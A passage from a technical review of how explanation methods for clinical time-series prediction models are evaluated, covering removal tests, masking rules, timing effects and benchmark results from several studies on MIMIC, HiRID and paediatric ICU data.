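In the I-RNN it does not, because elapsed time remains an input. The elapsed time for lactate is zero exactly when staff have just measured lactate, so it includes all the information in the indicator, plus the age of the last result.

The network can also learn to use this information and ignore the result. In its equations, suppose training sets the lactate weight $w_n$ and the recurrent weights to zero, while large biases keep the candidate state and the update gate close to 1. The state is then about 1 at every step, whatever the lactate value. With a baseline of 0 and no bias in the decay rate, lactate's contribution becomes

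$$w_o\,e^{-w_\gamma\delta_t},$$

which depends only on the time δ since the last test. With an output weight of 1.2 and a decay of 0.2 per hour, lactate adds 1.20 right after a test, 0.80 after two hours and 0.24 after eight.

The risk curve for this network could still look right. If patients with a lactate of 4 were last tested two hours ago and patients with a lactate of 1 were last tested eight hours ago, the curve rises from a risk of 0.24 at a lactate of 1 to 0.80 at a lactate of 4.

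Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but the real network probably relies on timing. On the intervention task, it did better than an ordinary GRU that wasn't given elapsed times, even though it cannot combine features. Elapsed time is the most obvious source of this advantage. The network may use it to discount old results, which would be sensible, or as a sign that staff were concerned. The AUROC doesn't show which.

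Testing habits also affect contributions through the number of time steps, because each entry that staff make updates every feature's state, even for features whose values are filled in. Suppose lactate's state starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 0.8 with each update, and its output weight is 1.5. Ignoring decay, lactate contributes 0.60 after one step and 1.05 after three. The two extra steps could come from a nurse recording the heart rate. Deleting the elapsed times would not remove this effect.

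Lübberstedt and colleagues tried harder to keep testing habits out of their model. They averaged repeat tests from the same day and filled in every missing value, so the only information left about those habits was the number and spacing of test days. A separate model that received only counts and time spans still reached an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. When they swapped the input channels of different laboratory tests, the full model's AUROC fell to 0.57, which they take as evidence that it relies on the values. It probably does, but swapping the channels could also disrupt any use the model makes of timing.

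### Varying the times and keeping the values

A more direct test changes when measurements happened without changing any value in the table:

1. Find a time step at which lactate was filled in. For example, the last result was from 6:00, and at 10:00 staff recorded only vital signs.
2. Insert a lactate test at 10:00 with the same result as at 6:00. The forward-filled table is unchanged.
3. Recalculate the elapsed times from 10:00 onwards, along with the indicators if the model receives them.
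4. Run the model again and record the change in log-odds.
5. Repeat for many patients, separately for high and normal results.

This test needs no masking rule, and a hospital could easily have produced the altered record. It also adds no time step, because the 10:00 row already exists. An explanation that assigns lactate's whole effect to its value implies that the prediction will not change.

Separating high from normal results shows what the model uses the timing for. The table compares two networks with the decay of 0.2 per hour from the example above. In one, a fresh lactate of 4 contributes +1.2 and a fresh lactate of 1 contributes −0.4, and both contributions fade as the measurement gets older. The other is the network that ignores the result.

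| Network | Repeat of a lactate of 4 | Repeat of a lactate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts old results | +0.66 | −0.22 |
| Uses only the time since the test | +0.66 | +0.66 |

If adding a new normal lactate result lowers the predicted risk, the model is using the result as information about the patient. If it raises the risk, the model is responding to the fact that someone ordered the test, and the display should attribute the contribution to testing instead of to lactate. A real network may respond to both, so researchers should compare these changes in risk with the typical change from altering the result while keeping the measurement times fixed.

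Researchers can also add a lactate test to the record of a patient who never had one, setting the result to the mean that the software had filled in. If the prediction doesn't change, the model treats an average result the same as a missing one, as with the P/F ratio. They can test the effect of extra time steps by repeating all the latest vital signs at a new time and checking whether lactate's contribution changes by more than the passage of time explains.

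## What has been measured on clinical prediction models

Most clinical test results so far, including those for DeltaSHAP and TIMING, come from papers that introduce an explanation method and compare it with older ones. The researchers choose the masking rule for these tests, and their own method usually scores best. Fan and colleagues compared six existing methods without introducing a new one. They used PyHealth, an open-source package for clinical prediction that most of them are affiliated with.

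Fan and colleagues list four earlier benchmarks. In one, Meng and colleagues evaluated deep-learning models on MIMIC-IV in 2022. In the title of another, published in 2024, Brankovic and colleagues described the most popular methods as "untrustworthy but could be useful". According to Fan and colleagues, only Brankovic's group covered different tasks, and neither group compared methods across combinations of model and task or published its code.

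### Better than a random ranking

The new benchmark has three tasks on MIMIC-IV: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The inputs are diagnosis codes, laboratory results, and the time between them. For each task, the researchers trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, because the slower explanation methods could not handle more.

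The six methods are integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, LIME, GIM and gradient-weighted attention. LIME makes randomly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. GIM changes how gradients pass through attention layers, because other parts of a transformer can compensate when one part is disturbed. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies a model's attention weights by their gradients and combines the results. It needs an attention layer, so it has only six pairings.

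The score for each pairing is

$$\text{comprehensiveness} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

If each pairing were a coin toss, a method no better than a random ranking would win all nine only once in 512 tries, so the evidence that integrated gradients and KernelSHAP beat a random ranking is good. Such a method would win at least six of nine about 25% of the time, so the evidence for DeepLIFT and LIME is weak. The evidence for the paper's claim that gradient-weighted attention is the most faithful method is also weak, since four or more wins out of six would happen 34% of the time by chance. The pairings also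 share patients and tasks, so they are less independent than coin tosses.

Fan and colleagues say that gradient-weighted attention succeeded with one exception, the transformer predicting length of stay. That model was right in 24% of cases, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two models. However, gradient-weighted attention did worse than integrated gradients twice, and this exception cannot explain both results.

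The combined score trades comprehensiveness against sufficiency in a way that doesn't follow from the definition of faithfulness. An explanation with a comprehensiveness of 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.30 scores 0.14, lower than one with 0.15 and 0, which scores 0.15. If removing the top-ranked inputs raises the prediction slightly, a worse explanation can get a higher score. With a comprehensiveness of −0.05, a perfect sufficiency of 0 gives −0.05, while a poor one of 0.60 gives −0.02. Counting wins also ignores the size of each lead.

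The paper does not state what replaces the removed inputs, which makes a close result such as four of six hard to interpret.

Because the samples were random, the ketoacidosis results are almost entirely about explanations of low-risk predictions. On ketoacidosis, the transformer was right 99.68% of the time but had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of only 0.09. These two figures imply that at most about 0.34% of samples are positive, so 1,000 random samples would contain around three patients with ketoacidosis. For death, the same calculation with StageNet's figures gives between 30 and 70 patients who died.

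LIME may have done badly because it used only 200 altered copies per patient. A table with 432 cells, like the one in the first section, has more unknown contributions than that. Using more copies would take longer, and LIME would already need an estimated 64 hours for all the mortality cases. The researchers reported that integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and that gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

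Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, also compared integrated gradients with a random ranking. Their model uses MIMIC-III data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. It combines a recurrent network for the measurements with a language model for the clinical notes. They set the highest-ranked time points to zero and recorded the AUROC.

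| Time points set to zero | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
| 15 | 0.585 | 0.632 |

The explanation beats the random ranking at every level, but zeroing five random time points produces 0.104 of the total fall of 0.166. With fifteen time points, random removal accounts for 81% of the fall. Reporting only the first column would therefore make the explanation look far better than it is.

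Part of the drop in performance may come from impossible inputs, because setting a categorical measurement to all zeros leaves the patient with no category. Three of the five most important features in this test were Glasgow Coma Scale scores, and the paper gives another score from that scale as an example of a categorical input. In the clinical notes, by contrast, masking fifteen random words or word fragments lowered the AUROC of a text-only model by 0.001, while masking the fifteen highest-ranked ones lowered it by 0.066.

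A final-year medical student marked the important measurements in 200 of the cases. Three of the student's five most useful features were also in the model's top five: the total coma score, the motor score and oxygen saturation. Height and weight were on neither list, yet when the researchers trained a measurements-only network without them, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.78. Both features are often missing and filled with default values, so the network may have used them as a sign of what staff had recorded. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that changes in weight could also reflect fluid balance. The fall is small, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so chance could explain some of it.

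### The masking rule changes the winner

Yeo and colleagues repeated their removal test with three masking rules on the same networks, so their study is the most informative of the group about why rankings conflict. They used the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, with more than 130 variables. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days. They explained five models, most of them transformers that process a patient's measurements as a sequence of events.

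Their own method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Each entry covers a small group of variables over certain periods. One entry, for example, covers low carbon dioxide and a negative base excess in the blood, which together suggest acidosis. Another network, the selector, picks the entries that matter for each patient's prediction.

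The table shows AOPC for one of the five models, a transformer that sorts each measured value into a bin. Each score is an average over the tasks and both databases. The columns show, in order, three ways of removing a value: replacing it with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, deleting the event, and replacing the value with the variable's median.

| Method | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
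|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.197 | 0.092 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.063 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.191 | 0.085 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.022 |

The paper's abstract does not say which method was most faithful, but its introduction states that the sparse autoencoder was the most faithful on four of five models. This holds only under the nearest-value rule. The sparse autoencoder led on two models under the deletion rule and on one under the median rule. Integrated gradients led on three models under the median rule, as expected, because the researchers computed them with the median as the reference value.

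Among the four models with attention weights, integrated gradients did better than attention on three when values were replaced with the nearest value and on all four when they were replaced with the median, but attention did better on three when events were deleted. A likely reason is that replacing a lactate of 4 with the median tests whether the result matters, while deleting it also tests whether the existence of the test matters, and attention weights measure how much the model uses an event as a whole. For the network that only counts lactate tests, deleting tests would change the prediction, but replacing their values with the median would not.

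These are plain attention weights, while Fan and colleagues weighted theirs by gradients, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But if the choice of masking rule can reverse this comparison on one set of models, it could also have determined the four-to-two result in the PyHealth benchmark.

Yeo and colleagues consider the nearest-value rule the most realistic, but like forward filling, it hardly changes a steady series. It therefore favours explanations that point to values unlike those around them.

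The sparse autoencoder also had an advantage in training because its selector was trained with two penalties that closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. One is small only if the prediction drops when the selected entries are removed, and the other is small only if the selected entries alone reproduce the prediction. Both apply to the model's internal numbers, not to the patient's record. This advantage does not explain the whole result, because when the researchers trained a selector with the same penalties directly on the internal numbers, without the dictionary, its AOPC was only 0.038.

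The ranking also depends on the model and the task. On STraTS, a transformer that mixes the variables more thoroughly, the sparse autoencoder scored 0.016 with the nearest value and integrated gradients scored 0.067. On the binned transformer, the autoencoder scored higher for predicting death on MIMIC-III (0.149 against 0.086) but lower for predicting length of stay on the same database (0.041 against 0.050).

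A method's score can change with the choice of patients. Yeo and colleagues took the binned transformer trained to predict death on MIMIC-III and ran it unchanged on later patients from MIMIC-IV. Its AUROC stayed at 0.86, but the AOPC of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045, while that of attention weights fell only from 0.100 to 0.097. Both databases come from the same hospital, so testing on patients from a different hospital could change the scores more.

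Some low scores in this study are weak evidence about the original methods, because the researchers tested modified versions. FIT and WinIT normally need a generator trained on regular time steps, but the researchers used a version that deletes events instead, because it worked best on their irregular data. They also adapted ExtremalMask (called Extrmask earlier), but it scored close to random and they left it out. When Jang and colleagues compared methods on regular hourly data, ExtremalMask had the highest comprehensiveness by a wide margin. The most obvious difference between the two tests is the data format.

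One of the published numbers also looks wrong. Dynamask's average AOPC on STraTS is 0.034 over six combinations of task and database, but the detailed results list 0.204 for one combination and 0.033 for another. The average and the detailed results can all be right only if the other four combinations average less than zero.

### Faithful and plausible explanations on the same models

Yeo and colleagues measured plausibility as the chance that a method ranks a severe value on SOFA above another value, so 0.50 is no better than random. These are the results for a version of the binned transformer that first learned to forecast measurements:

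| Method | Faithfulness (AOPC, nearest value) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.054 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.55 |
| WinIT | 0.030 | 0.61 |
| Cluster-TCAV | 0.026 | 0.46 |
| Attention weights | 0.019 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.50 |

WinIT agrees best with SOFA, which makes it the most plausible method here, but its faithfulness score is well under half that of the autoencoder. Choosing a method for this model by agreement with SOFA would therefore lose a good deal of faithfulness. Cluster-TCAV, which groups similar events and gives every event in a group the same importance, is several times more faithful than a random ranking but less plausible.

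The SOFA scores could also provide a harder comparison than a random ranking. The researchers could remove values in order of SOFA severity, without using any explanation, and measure how far the prediction moves. If it moves by 0.05, integrated gradients do no better on this model than ranking values by SOFA severity.

Four experienced clinicians also rated 30 of the dictionary's labels, which a language model had written, and gave them average scores of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. The clinicians could see the variables and example patients, so their scores show that the labels describe the dictionary entries well, but not that the predictive model relies on those entries. There is better evidence of that from removing entries. Removing the 26 highest-ranked of 64 selected entries changed the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 random ones.

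In another comparison, clinicians and a language model judged written explanations. The autoencoder's advantage in concepts and usefulness came largely from the labels, and without them it no longer clearly beat ordinary contributions. The judges also voted on faithfulness, but they could not tell from a paragraph of text what a network had computed. The researchers warn that a language model can write a fluent explanation from any source.

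With the model and the dictionary fixed, selectors trained from different random starting points agreed on about 53 of the 64 entries they chose for a patient. This indicates roughly how much the explanation depends on chance.

### Smooth heat maps

Clinicians who watch a display over several hours would probably prefer explanations that change gradually. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, treat sudden changes as a sign that an explanation method has failed. Their model predicts whether circulatory failure will begin in the next 12 hours. The data come from HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database, and include 231 features every five minutes for up to seven days.

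The paper compares 14 explanation methods on two patients, using visual inspection of the heat maps. With most gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods, maps for predictions five minutes apart looked very different. The gradient and SHAP methods gave nearly all the importance to the current time step. FIT's scores fluctuated. Dynamask and ExtremalMask produced smoother maps, in which importance rose before the failure began. The paper recommends methods of this kind.

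The study had no removal test and no random ranking, so it shows which maps are smooth but not which are faithful. Dynamask is trained with a penalty on abrupt changes, so its maps would be fairly smooth whatever the model did. A map that is nearly blank for past values may be correct if the model relies on the latest ones. The task also defines failure partly by lactate, so a new lactate result could rightly change the whole explanation within five minutes. On the binned transformer of Yeo and colleagues, Dynamask scored below integrated gradients under all three masking rules.

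The task covers only patients who are not already in circulatory failure, but the paired maps come from time steps during a failure. The model may have had no training labels for those time steps, and its outputs there could be erratic for reasons unrelated to the explanation method.

One of the observations does bear on faithfulness. Some occlusion and permutation maps appeared to give importance to later measurements, although the model is supposed to use only past and current data. If the model cannot use later data, those contributions are wrong. But it groups neighbouring time steps into segments before its attention layers, and a segment might let some later data through. Changing one later measurement and running the model again would show whether this happens. A leak would also inflate the model's accuracy, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.68, against 0.35 for an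 ordinary transformer.

Yadav and Subbian are right that a model with frequent predictions produces too many contributions to examine individually. One seven-day stay has 2,016 predictions, and each can have a contribution from every one of 465,696 cells. That is about 939 million contributions for one patient, or about half as many if the software leaves out the future. The contributions therefore have to be averaged, and Yadav and Subbian point out that there is no agreed way to do it.

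### An averaged ranking for critically ill children

Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) averaged contributions in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*. They studied 9,855 stays in the paediatric intensive-care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, 4% of which ended in death. Their recurrent network used 398 features and updated its prediction every hour. At 12 hours it had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 for two standard risk scores.

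The network receives changes from hour to hour instead of the values themselves. The researchers consider this an advantage for explanations, because replacing a change with zero means that nothing changed. But replacing a change with zero also shifts every later value. If a child's heart rate goes from 100 to 130 and then to 110, the changes are +30 and −20. Replacing the +30 with zero gives 100, 100 and 80, although the child's heart rate was never 80.

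They used two explanation methods, KernelSHAP with zero as the reference and the Learned Binary Mask, which searches for a small set of changes whose removal reduces the predicted risk to almost zero. For each method, they averaged absolute contributions over each child's stay and then over 2,008 test stays.

The two rankings shared 39 of their top 50 features, whereas two random lists would share about six. Ho and colleagues find this reassuring, but both methods remove inputs in the same way. The mask also cannot select a change that is already zero, which favours vital signs, because they change nearly every hour. Ranking features by how often they change, without using the network, might produce a similar list. The researchers raise this possibility for their comparisons between diagnoses, where antibiotics ranked high for children with sepsis, and leave testing it to later work.

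In the study, drugs and other treatments were among the important features for individual children whose risk was rising fast. In the ranking for all children, their contributions were small compared with those of the vital signs. Most children survived and were stable for most of their stay, so averaging over these long stable periods hid how much treatments contributed during crises.

The same problem affects age. After the first hour, a child's age increases by only an hour at a time. No fixed characteristic appears in the mask's top 50, whereas age had the largest reported role in the Danish trauma study of Millarch and colleagues, who counted it once per patient. Children and injured adults differ in many ways, but the two ways of averaging would produce different results even for the same patients.

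Ho and colleagues judged both rankings by their agreement with clinical knowledge. They argue that such evaluations must be qualitative because there is no true answer to compare with, but removal tests do not need one. They had what they needed to delete the top-ranked changes and compare the result with that of deleting random or frequently changing ones.

### What is missing from clinical papers

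Na Pattalung and colleagues also published averaged contributions with little or no testing, as did Millarch and colleagues. Three papers are too few to show how common this is. Haas and colleagues cite a review of cardiac studies that gives a count, but the review also covers models that do not follow patients over time.

Researchers can quickly move from averaged contributions to claims about disease. In *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, Wang, Bai and Jin (2026) trained a recurrent network on vital signs, drug doses and diaphragm ultrasound videos from patients on ventilators, then averaged SHAP values over time windows. The abstract reports that diaphragm movement and heart rate variation were influential for predicting delirium, and calls this consistent with a link between lungs and brain. Such a link is a claim about physiology,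 whereas the SHAP values describe how the network makes its predictions.

According to the abstract, one of the strongest predictors of a weak diaphragm was how much the diaphragm thickens during a breath. The study defines a weak diaphragm partly by that same measurement, with a cut-off of 20%. Anyone who knew the definition would expect this ranking, so it is poor evidence that SHAP describes this network correctly.

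None of the five studies that compare explanations, from the PyHealth benchmark to the paediatric study, tests whether a risk curve or an averaged contribution is faithful. The closest is the study by Yeo and colleagues, which evaluates a method called Cluster-TCAV. This method averages the importance of each group of events over the training patients, then uses that average to explain every new patient. With nearest-value replacement, its score was between 33% and 77% of the score for integrated gradients, depending on the model. The two methods also differ in other ways, so averaging may not be the only reason for the gap.

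A more direct version would be easy to add to any of these benchmarks. Researchers could rank the features by their average contribution in the training patients, run the usual removal test using that single ranking for every test patient, and compare the score with the one obtained using each patient's own ranking. If the two scores are close, the average describes most patients well. If the average ranking does little better than a random order, papers should not present it as a description of what the model uses.
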